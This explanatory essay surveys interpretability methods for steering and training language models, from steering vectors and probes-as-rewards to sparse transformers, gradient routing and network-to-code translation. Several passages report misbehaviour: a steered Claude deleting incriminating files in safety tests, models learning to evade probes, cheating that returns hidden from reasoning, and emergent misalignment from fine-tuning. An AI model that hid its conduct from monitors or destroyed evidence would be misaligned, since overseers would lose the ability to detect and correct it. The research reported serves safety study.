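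Much of the effect can be explained by the model reacting to its own off-topic text, which doesn't require it to sense the interference. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself more often than the steered one, in 7–13.5% of cases. It is harder to explain why the steered model stays on topic after restarting, since the on-topic text in front of it accounts for only about half of the improvement. Setting 26 SAE features to zero cut the number of restarts by a quarter, so these features seem to contribute.

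Telling Llama-3.3-70B to return to the question if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of successful recoveries to 14.8%. Such recovery could protect a model against someone who tampers with its activations. It could also weaken steering that a developer adds for safety, because, as McKenzie and colleagues note, the model cannot tell the two apart. They deliberately used steering vectors irrelevant to the question, so it is unclear whether a model would also recover from being steered towards something relevant, such as stricter refund decisions.

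### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 during safety tests

Anthropic has found a use for steering that doesn't require it to work better than a prompt. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company tested it on 100 invented scenarios where it could act unethically, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It never did. But in more than 80% of cases it also wrote that the situation looked like a test, so it might not behave as well in real work. Telling the model that the scenario was real wouldn't settle this, since the model could disbelieve it.

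So the researchers tried to reduce the suspicion directly, as Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes. They gathered fourteen vectors that might represent it. Ten were SAE features with labels like "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted one vector at a time, at every token, and reran the scenarios.

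All fourteen vectors made the model mention tests less often. With some of them it also began to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. The rate was more often 1–5% or zero. In one case the steered model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files, which it had emphatically refused to do before. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering. On a second set of tests, about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to at most a few cases in 50. On a third, about financial crime, it stayed at zero.

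Strong enough steering might make any model misbehave just by confusing it, so the researchers ran two checks. They steered with ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced talk of tests less than the chosen features did, and produced no misbehaviour. The researchers also used a classifier to discard transcripts full of nonsense.

These checks make it unlikely that pushing in just any direction would have had the same effect, but other doubts remain. The 8–9% is the highest of fourteen results, so luck probably inflates it a little. A classifier that catches gibberish may miss slightly worse reasoning. The model that deleted the files did so without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves unprompted, and Anthropic says the push may have weakened its reasoning in that case. Anthropic also can't rule out that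 some vectors mixed suspicion with good conduct, so that subtracting the suspicion also removed some of the good conduct, though the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour.

No one knows how suspicion and good behaviour are connected inside the model, either. Anthropic points out that the model need not be scheming, because noticing a test might just remind it of its principles. The experiment still answered the practical question reasonably well. Some of the good behaviour on these tests depended on the model's suspicion, though most of it apparently didn't, and the company concluded that it needed more realistic tests. Anthropic needed the vector only during a test, so it didn't have to know what else the vector did in every sort of conversation, as a shop running a steered assistant all year would.

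## Can training be steered from the inside?

Unlike steering, training leaves a lasting change in the weights, so developers who could choose what a model learns from each example would have less to correct afterwards. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, set out this goal, which he calls intentional design, in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). He compares ordinary training to selective breeding and intentional design to genetic engineering. At present, developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. He wants them to see what the model would learn from an example beforehand, and then let it learn only part of that.

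### A maths lesson in pirate speech

McGrath's example is a text that works through simple sums in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also learns to talk like a pirate all the time.

To separate the two lessons, Goodfire runs the text through the model and uses a sparse autoencoder to find how strongly each feature is present at each token. Call this strength *s*, and the feature's direction *d*. Goodfire also computes the gradient *g* at each token, which describes how the error would change if the residual stream changed there. The feature's score is

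average over all tokens of *s* × (*d* · *g*).

The feature contributes *s* × *d* to the stream, so the score estimates how the error would change if the feature were slightly stronger. A negative score means the error would fall, so training tends to strengthen the feature.

Suppose the text has three tokens. A pirate feature has strengths 4, 5 and 1, and its inner products with the gradient are −0.3, −0.1 and −0.1. Its score is (−1.2 − 0.5 − 0.1) / 3 = −0.6. An addition feature has strengths 2, 0 and 3 and inner products −0.1, −0.4 and −0.2, so its score is (−0.2 + 0 − 0.6) / 3 ≈ −0.27. Training on this text would strengthen the pirate feature more than the addition feature.

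The addition feature is inactive at the middle token, so that token adds nothing to the feature's score, even though the gradient there points strongly towards addition. The method, which McGrath himself calls "somewhat hacky", can therefore miss a concept that training would introduce where the model doesn't yet use it. It also estimates the effect of one very small change, whereas training makes thousands.

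In Goodfire's version of this example, the text also strengthened features for encouraging language and for "transitional phrases beginning with So", which nobody had meant to teach. McGrath imagines a system in which a developer writes "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" and a language model uses the feature labels to decide which changes to drop. In a more ambitious version, the language model would check every example against a written constitution.

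He describes intentional design as a middle ground between developers' two existing options: accepting any program that gives the right outputs on the training data, or writing the program by hand. Developers would specify more than the outputs but still leave much of the program to training. The shop, for example, could let its assistant learn the refund limit from old conversations but not the link between large refunds and furniture. The shop still wouldn't know how the network compares $220 with the limit.

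### Why deleting the direction fails

The obvious way to drop the pirate lesson is to delete its direction from the gradient. If *d* has length 1, this means replacing *g* with

*g*′ = *g* − (*g* · *d*)*d*.

In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath says blocking the gradient works very poorly, because pirate speech still lowers the error and training finds another way to produce it. He says components that support being a pirate are spread throughout the model, so if developers block the gradient halfway through, training will use the later components.

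Suppose, as a toy example, that the amount of pirate speech is *a* + *b*, where *a* is a weight in an early layer and *b* is a weight in a later one. Both start at 0, and the error is (1 − *a* − *b*)². Ordinary training raises both weights equally until each is 0.5. If a developer deletes every update to *a*, training raises *b* to 1 instead, and the model talks just as much like a pirate.

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one when both use the same words. Deleting these directions from the weight gradient throughout fine-tuning barely changed the result: 26.6% of answers were misaligned,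 compared with 26.7% without the deletion.

Changing what lowers the error works better. In the toy model, suppose the developer adds 1 to the amount of pirate speech during training. The error becomes (1 − *a* − *b* − 1)², which is already zero, so neither weight moves. When the developer removes the extra 1 after training, the model doesn't talk like a pirate.

A prompt can serve the same purpose. In inoculation prompting, developers instruct the model to show the unwanted behaviour during training, then remove the instruction when the model is used. Because the instruction already produces the behaviour, training doesn't need to change the weights as much to produce it.

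### Persona vectors and forecasts

Developers first have to know what a model will learn from a dataset. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program introduced persona vectors partly for this purpose. The vectors represent traits such as flattery and a tendency to make things up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method requires only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure carries out the remaining steps and ends by taking the usual difference of averages.

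To forecast the effect of some training data, researchers compare its answers with the ones the model would have given to the same questions. If *h* is the average activation for the data's answers, *h*₀ the average for the model's own answers and *v* the persona vector, the predicted shift is

(*h* − *h*₀) · *v*.

If the number is large and positive, training on the data will probably strengthen the trait. The comparison with the model's own answers matters because some subjects might produce a high reading regardless of the answer.

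Persona vectors seem to occur in models other than the ones they were first found in. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports them very early in the training of another open model, Apertus-8B, and vectors taken from early versions of the model could still steer the finished chat model.

Other groups have used activations to forecast where emergent misalignment will appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterward. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far a prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts before fine-tuning. In all twelve settings tested, the greater this distance was, the less fine-tuning affected the answer.

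These forecasts show which questions bad data will affect, but a developer with a large, respectable-looking dataset wants to know whether it contains anything bad. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to find this out for Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training on such pairs makes a model more likely to write answers like the preferred ones.

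The Goodfire researchers used a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B to find groups of features that were more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Then they trained the model and measured how the activity of these groups changed in its own answers. Their forecast of these changes accounted for 90% of the variation. When they forecast changes for particular kinds of prompt, this fell to 58%, partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

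The forecast and the outcome rely on the same features, so the 90% leaves out anything those features miss. Still, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes real problems that the method found. Some preferred answers complied with harmful requests because the user had presented them as fiction. Others contained web links on sensitive topics, or praised users for nonsensical theories of physics. One group, which few people would think to test for, consisted of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish. Training made the model more likely to do all of these things, and the links it produced were almost always invented.

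To check the method, the researchers rewrote 5% of the training examples so that some answers mentioned goblins. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half its answers, including those on unrelated subjects. The researchers used the method to identify the cause, and several changes to the data or the training largely removed the behavior.

There is also reason to doubt that activations give a complete forecast. Nadaf calculated the first step of fine-tuning on insecure code and measured how far it would push the model towards misaligned answers to unrelated prompts. This predicted fairly well how far the answers to each prompt would shift over the next 375 steps (a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80). But much of the prediction reflected how easily the answers to a prompt change under any fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on the same code presented as teaching material.

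*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of a small Qwen model, each trained to have a different trait. The traits formed six clusters in the models' behaviour, but only the empathy cluster also appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain. Traits that should be opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, moved the activations in directions no more opposed than those of random pairs. So even an accurate vector for one trait may be of little use for predicting which other traits will change with it.

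### Training with the unwanted trait turned up

Preventative steering uses a persona vector in the way the toy model suggests. Developers add the vector for an unwanted trait while they fine-tune the model, then remove the vector before the model is used.

The effect depends on the strength and direction of the steering. In the toy model, adding only 0.6 leaves an error that training removes by raising *a* + *b* to 0.4, so the model still learns some pirate speech. Adding 1.5 lowers *a* + *b* to −0.5, which makes the model less like a pirate than it was at the start. Subtracting 1 raises *a* + *b* to 2, even though subtracting might seem the more natural way to discourage pirate speech. Drake and Eberstadt got a similar result in an experiment that Nadaf describes, where steering a model away from a bad persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, although they ran each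 condition only once.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, used the method while teaching a model new facts. They suspected that training on new facts would make a model more likely to make things up, because a recent fact and an invented one are equally unfamiliar to it. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its original training, each worded in 20 ways.

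Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also made more things up. Steering against this at run time brought fabrication back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventative steering also returned fabrication to its original level, with accuracy at 79% and less loss of general knowledge. The model still failed to learn about one in seven of the facts it would have learned through ordinary fine-tuning.

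The best independent check is less encouraging. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on answers full of flattery or fabrication, which raised the measured trait to 89–100%. At the highest strength tested, preventative steering reduced flattery to 28–76%, depending on the model, and fabrication only to 70–95%. These results may understate what the method can do, because Tang and colleagues steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them.

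They also measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from a standard test. The table shows the results for invention, in per cent.

| Model | Invention left after steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

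The vector for invention affected refusals far more than invention. This side effect was welcome, and the vector may mostly have prevented damage, since the fine-tuning data seems to have weakened refusals. But the vector for flattery made Llama slightly worse on the same test (from 8.2% to 11.9%), while its result on another safety test improved slightly. The answers stayed coherent, and the models kept enough of their general knowledge that a developer who checked only those two things would not have noticed these side effects. Each figure comes from a single run.

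### Removing a concept while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes a concept instead of adding it. At every step of training, the code removes the concept's direction from the activations:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*,

where *v* has length 1. After training, the developers stop deleting it.

This resembles the failed attempt to delete the pirate direction from the gradient, but it changes what lowers the error. If the direction never reaches the later layers, writing more of it can't reduce the error, so training doesn't push the model to do so. The method can still fail if the model can produce the behaviour another way.

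Nadaf's study is also a close independent test of this idea. Deleting the reckless-speaker directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while deleting random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Deleting the same directions only after training instead, while the model ran, removed about a third of the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt also found reductions in two models of other sizes.

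However, the deletion also kept the model from learning the narrow task of giving bad advice, which was the experiment's intended lesson. Its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser on one subject may be part of what the deleted directions represent. The same deletion did not impair the model's learning of a harmless task.

A more selective method did better. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned. They then looked for features that had changed and that passed a test in both directions: steering with the feature made the original model misbehave, and steering the opposite way improved the misaligned copy. They chose 20 such features. When fine-tuning the original model again, they added a penalty for each feature that grew beyond its usual strength:

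λ × max(0, *z* − *z*₀)²,

where *z* is the feature's strength in the model being trained, *z*₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If *z*₀ is 2, a strength of 5 costs 9λ and a strength of 1 costs nothing. (For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty works the other way round.)

Across six kinds of bad training data, this method cut emergent misalignment by 93%. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. Features found using financial advice also worked for the other subjects. Penalising random features, or those that had changed most, worked less well or not at all, so testing features in both directions seems to have helped. In the researchers' own comparison, the method balanced safety and learning better than preventative steering, inoculation prompting or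 a general penalty for departing from the original model.

With longer training, though, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. Freezing all the later layers didn't prevent this. Tests suggest that the model had come to rely on other features in the same layer. Penalising 20 features discouraged one way of learning to give bad advice, but the training data still rewarded it.

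### A probe as the judge

A detector can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this method to reduce false claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked Gemma's claims with web searches, and the researchers trained probes to reproduce its verdicts from Gemma's activations.

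1. Gemma writes an answer. One probe finds the factual claims, and another estimates how likely each one is to be false.
2. For each suspicious claim, Gemma decides in a separate exchange whether to keep, withdraw or correct it, and writes a suitable reply.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the reply. A probe on the copy's activations estimates whether the reply has dealt with the error.
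4. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for being legible and on topic. Reinforcement learning makes replies with high rewards more likely.

Goodfire reports that its full system, which uses probes and 32 attempts at each correction, makes 58% fewer false claims than the original model. The trained model alone accounts for only 10 percentage points of that reduction. Another 35 come from inserting the corrections while Gemma is still writing, which makes the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. The untrained model with the same probes and inserted corrections made about 30% fewer false claims.

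The model made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it didn't improve by saying less. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by 2 points, while nine other benchmark scores moved by a point or less. With probes, the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 in computing, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything. Gemini both supplied the labels and judged the final results, so a mistake it makes consistently could count as a success, although the researchers audited its work by hand.

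*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), from a separate group, describes a similar reward for systems that look up documents before answering. A frozen critic uses the activity of the model's attention heads to estimate the risk that an answer is made up, and training weighs this risk against the answer's accuracy.

### Losing an independent check

The main objection to steering training this way is that a model trained against an internal detector may learn to evade the detector instead of behaving better. Developers would then be unable to use the detector to check whether the model's behavior had improved.

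Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain an invented fact, and a probe that never raises false alarms catches 80% of them, so it flags 4% of all answers. After the model is trained against the probe, the probe flags only 0.4%, but developers can't tell from this figure how often the model still invents facts. If the probe still catches 80% of inventions, the true rate has fallen from 5% to 0.5%. If it now catches only 10%, the true rate has fallen only slightly, to 4%.

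OpenAI saw something like this when it penalised a model for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning. The host of The Cognitive Revolution reminded McGrath that the cheating fell at first, then came back without showing up in the reasoning. A similar failure inside the model could be worse, because people may turn to internal tools when they no longer trust what a model writes. Amodei's proposed scan of finished models also works only if training hasn't optimised against it.

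Goodfire's main reply is that the reward probes read a frozen copy of the model, whose activations the model in training can change only through the text it writes. The researchers bet that writing better corrections would be easier for the model than writing text that misleads the probe. They seem to have been right for hallucinations. The reward probes ranked corrections about equally well with activations from the trained model or the frozen one. The probes that detect false claims also still worked on the trained model. With no corrections inserted, 88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they found 61% of all false claims. McGrath adds that when training went on for too long, the model became incoherent before the reward stopped measuring what it should.

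This is good evidence about one behaviour in one mid-sized model. Freezing a judge doesn't correct the mistakes it already makes. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested frozen reward models on control tasks that involved no language model. Freezing was enough when the reward model already captured the true goal, but when it didn't, the agent exploited its errors and performance collapsed.

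Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, also acknowledges that the research organisation FAR.AI found set-ups in which models learned to get past a probe. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he called the evidence mixed and speculated that a probe might keep working when a model learns from pairs of answers but not in long runs of reinforcement learning.

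McGrath's other suggestion is to use different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. Testing happens once before release, so developers could use slower, more thorough methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model for days. If a training tool and a testing tool each miss 10% of problems, together they miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same problems. McGrath recognises that they may miss the same problems, because the most successful tools so far rest on the same assumption about how models represent concepts. He says that his proposed solutions are all hypothetical for now, so this suggestion has much less support than the frozen copy.

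Goodfire is fairly cautious about using these methods for now. McGrath would not use them on a leading company's most capable model yet. He would first want proof that they don't make faults harder to find, which could come from exercises in which investigators search for a planted fault. Balsam advises against using them to make a model less deceptive.

Hallucination is a convenient place to start because a web search can show whether a claim is true, while nobody can look up whether a model intends to deceive its users. The method is therefore easiest to trust where developers already have another check, and its main advantage there is costing about a ninetieth as much as that check.

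### Compared with better data

McGrath concedes that developers could solve the pirate problem by other means, such as generating the same sums without the pirate speech. He argues for working inside the model because real datasets contain too many accidental lessons for anyone to anticipate. In reinforcement learning, developers can't read the data in advance, because the model produces it during training.

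So far, interpretability has helped more with finding the unwanted traits a model learns in training than with preventing them. Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways of keeping a model from learning a planted trait: removing the parts of the data that taught it, subtracting a feature's score from the reward, steering the model during training, and using an inoculation prompt. All four reduced the traits. Removing individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits such as cheerfulness, but it was among the best methods for formatting habits such as bold type and emoji.

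In the later interview, Balsam said that filtering the data and changing the reward had roughly the same effects and side effects. This counts against the idea that internal methods allow more precise training. A developer who uses a sparse autoencoder to find bad examples and then deletes them is still training the model from the outside. None of Goodfire's methods fully removed the invented links or the flattery about physics, and the company now suggests rewriting some of the data.

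The tools also take work to use. Depending on the tool, developers have to train the sparse autoencoder, label examples for the probes, keep a frozen copy running during training, or, for BLOCK-EM, first produce a misaligned model. The meanings of a model's features may also drift as the model changes, which McGrath lists among the hardest unsolved problems. Inoculation prompting requires only a sentence, but the developer has to know in advance what it should say.

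The shop could divide the work in the same way. Before training, it could look for features that separate approved refunds from refused ones, and find that furniture is one of them. It could then add conversations about cheap furniture and expensive headphones, which would break the link between furniture and price without anyone editing the gradients directly. It would still have to write some examples between $180 and $230, because the old conversations contain none in that range.

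## Can a network be built, or translated, so that it works like code?

Choosing its training conversations carefully doesn't let the shop decide where in the network the refund rule ends up. Developers could instead constrain the network from the start so that its parts are easier to read or remove. Or they could train it normally, translate the result into ordinary code, and run the code.

### Most connections set to zero

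Even correct labels for every neuron don't show which neurons affect one another, because in an ordinary network each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one of the stream's numbers). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed most of these connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until the sparsest models had only about one in 1,000 left. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread a concept across a hundred neurons, so training tends to keep each concept in a few places.

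The researchers trained these small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or about an 86% probability for the right answer. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code about as well.

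The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the model's answer.

Another circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, allowed the researchers to predict mistakes. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model gets it right. With two among 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, so the model should wrongly close the list with one bracket. When the researchers tried longer lists, the complete model did fail in this way, as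 did ordinary models of similar ability. Finding a fault by studying the mechanism is much closer to reading `can_approve` than getting a test score is.

They interpreted three circuits this closely, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit would be hard to find without a task in mind, since its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, reports that people can interpret a substantial share of the remaining weights one by one, far more than in ordinary models. But the same weight can play different roles in different circuits, so changing it could still have side effects.

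The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope for a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, released in 2020, but don't expect to build leading models this way.

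A sparse model might still help people edit an ordinary one. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations from one to the other. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel from double to single and carried the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar attempt to change whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

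### Named concepts before the answer

Guide Labs, an AI company, has found a method that needs much less compute because it constrains only the last step of the calculation. The company released the first version of its model in February 2026 and announced it in *Steerling-8B*. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), gives the full account. The model has about 8 billion weights and fills in blocks of 64 blank tokens, in any order within a block, instead of writing one token after another.

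Before the model computes its scores, a concept module splits the final vector *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

Here *k* is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,000 concepts that Guide Labs named in advance, *u* is a similar sum for roughly 100,000 concepts that training finds by itself, and *ε* is the remainder. An automated system labelled passages of the training text with the named concepts, and training penalises the model when its concept strengths don't match those labels. If *W*ᵧ is the list of weights for scoring the token *y*, then

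score of *y* = *k* · *W*ᵧ + *u* · *W*ᵧ + *ε* · *W*ᵧ.

Suppose a concept for refunds is present at strength 0.9, and its direction adds 2 points per unit of strength to the score of the word "manager". The concept then contributes 1.8 points, so deleting it from the sum lowers the score by exactly 1.8. The contribution is exact here because the concept is part of the calculation, whereas a sparse autoencoder can only estimate it.

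The explanation is exact only for this last sum. The strength of 0.9 comes from dozens of ordinary layers that nobody has explained. The shop might learn that concepts for refunds and furniture both favoured "manager", but not whether the model compared $220 with $200. A concept can also contain information that its name doesn't suggest. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. They explicitly do not claim that the whole model is understandable. They report that concepts account for about 89% of the model's predictions after its last stage of training, but this figure includes concepts the model learned by itself during training.

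It is hard to tell how much the concept module reduces Steerling's ability. The base model averaged 51.6% across seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the module's effect. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests, and five comparable models ranged from 27.9% to 55.4%.

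The better evidence comes from smaller models that Guide Labs trained both with and without the module. From these, Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module lowers performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. But the module made up about 89% of the weights in the smallest models, compared with 4% in Steerling. This handicapped the small models and made the later improvement look steeper. The reduction may well stay small in larger models, but these fits don't establish that.

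Editing a concept is harder than the formula suggests. To steer the model, Guide Labs also adds the concept's direction in several layers before the module, where the exact sum no longer predicts the result. After the main training, roughly a third of concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active however strongly the researchers steered the model toward them. The main training had not included this kind of steering. The researchers then trained the model further while steering it toward concepts, and rewarded it for responding. The table shows the average scores on 72 concepts, out of a maximum of 2.

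| Method | Concept present | Quality of text | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, after main training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Even a model with built-in concepts needed training in how to respond to steering. After that training, steering it worked about as well overall as prompting the earlier version.

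Suppressing a concept also had side effects. When the researchers subtracted a concept about publishing from the scores, the model became more likely to write unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", which happened to point the opposite way. They fixed this by lowering only the scores that the concept would have raised. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs demonstrates the intended use by finding the concepts behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, and suppressing them without retraining. A shop could suppress a concept for flattery in the same way, but it couldn't use a concept for refunds to change $200 to $150.

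### Knowledge in a removable part

Developers can also decide where the network stores what it learns from particular data. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2024, which they call gradient routing. In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a switch:

change in a weight = −*η* × *m* × (gradient for that weight),

where *η* sets the size of the step, and *m* is 1 or 0 depending on which part of the network the weight belongs to and what the text is about.

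This uses the same effect that made Goodfire's attempt to block pirate speech fail. In the toy model, blocking the early weight *a* moved all the pirate speech into the later weight *b*, so a developer can remove it by deleting *b*.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to knowledge that can be dangerous. The research company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every bank of neurons for each sensitive subject. For virology it works like this:

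1. When the model trains on a virology text, both the general weights and the virology module help to predict it. The module always learns from the text, and the general weights learn from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
2. When the model trains on general text, the general weights learn. Now and then a randomly chosen module is switched on too, so that the model gets used to working with or without it.
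3. After training, the developer leaves the virology module in for a trusted laboratory and deletes it for everyone else.

One training run with modules for four subjects gives 16 possible combinations of included and excluded subjects. Training a separate model for each combination, on data without the excluded subjects, would take 16 runs.

The researchers used a compute ratio to measure how well the separation holds. A ratio of 0.6 for a subject means that the model predicts texts on it as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. In a small model trained on children's stories, topics whose modules were kept scored 0.95 on average, and general stories scored 0.94. Stories about deadlines scored 0.61 with their module deleted. A model that had never seen those stories scored 0.65, so deleting the module removed about as much ability as leaving the stories out of training.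 The remaining ability comes from general text, which also teaches a model how stories go.

An 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp gave similar results. The researchers then retrained it on about half a million tokens of the forbidden material. The GRAM model resisted relearning about as well as a model trained without that material, while retraining mostly reversed the effects of a method for unlearning after training. The researchers expect an attacker with more data or computing power to recover some of the knowledge, as with models trained on filtered data.

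GRAM had its clearest advantage when the researchers removed half of the labels. If developers filter out only the texts labelled as virology, the model still learns virology from the unlabelled ones. In this test, removed subjects scored 0.85 under filtering but only 0.60 under GRAM. The researchers tentatively suggest that once a module specialises in a subject, unlabelled texts on that subject mostly change the same module.

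The separation held in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. The two largest sizes had only one run each. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, larger models are still better than smaller ones at the subjects they are supposed to lack. The tests measured how well the models predict text, not whether they could help somebody carry out an attack, and nobody has tested how well the separation survives training to follow instructions. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it hasn't used the method in any Claude model and may never do so.

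This is control from the inside, because developers act on a part that they know holds the knowledge. They know this because they put the knowledge there, and they don't have to understand how the part works. The shop could keep its supplier's price list in such a module and delete the module when the contract ends. If it kept everything about refunds in another module, it could delete the refund rule but not edit it.

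### Turning small networks into Python

Translation starts from a trained network and produces a program that does the same thing. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this for small recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. If *x*ᵢ is the current item and *h*ᵢ is the memory, the network computes

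*h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ) and *y*ᵢ = *g*(*h*ᵢ),

where *y*ᵢ is the output and *f* and *g* are small networks. Their method, MIPS, replaces *f* and *g* with formulas.

1. It searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the weights in ways that leave the network's behaviour the same, and rounds those that are almost whole numbers.
3. It records the memory on many inputs and looks for a pattern. If the values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so they are 1.5 × *n* + 0.2 for *n* = 1, 2, 4 and 5. The network is storing a whole number.
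4. It looks for the shortest formulas that turn one memory into the next and a memory into an output, then writes them as Python.

In a network that adds two binary numbers, the memory formed four tight clusters, which stand for two bits: the digit to write and the digit to carry. A program for this can be very short:

```
carry = 0
for a, b in zip(first, second):
    total = a + b + carry
    output.append(total % 2)
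    carry = total // 2
```

An engineer can read this program, predict what it does with numbers of any length, and change one line. The program is also exact, whereas a network's memory drifts slightly around each cluster.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. GPT-4 Turbo, working from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. The researchers left out every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. The method also scales poorly, because it tries every way of matching clusters to combinations of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

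Later work has moved on to transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from a transformer designed for the purpose. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates more ordinary transformers into RASP, a small programming language whose operations resemble a transformer's. The paper finds that transformers trained on a single artificial task often contain a simple program if they also handle inputs longer than those in training. A language model learns a huge number of tasks at once, and the researchers leave open whether such a model contains a simple program for each.

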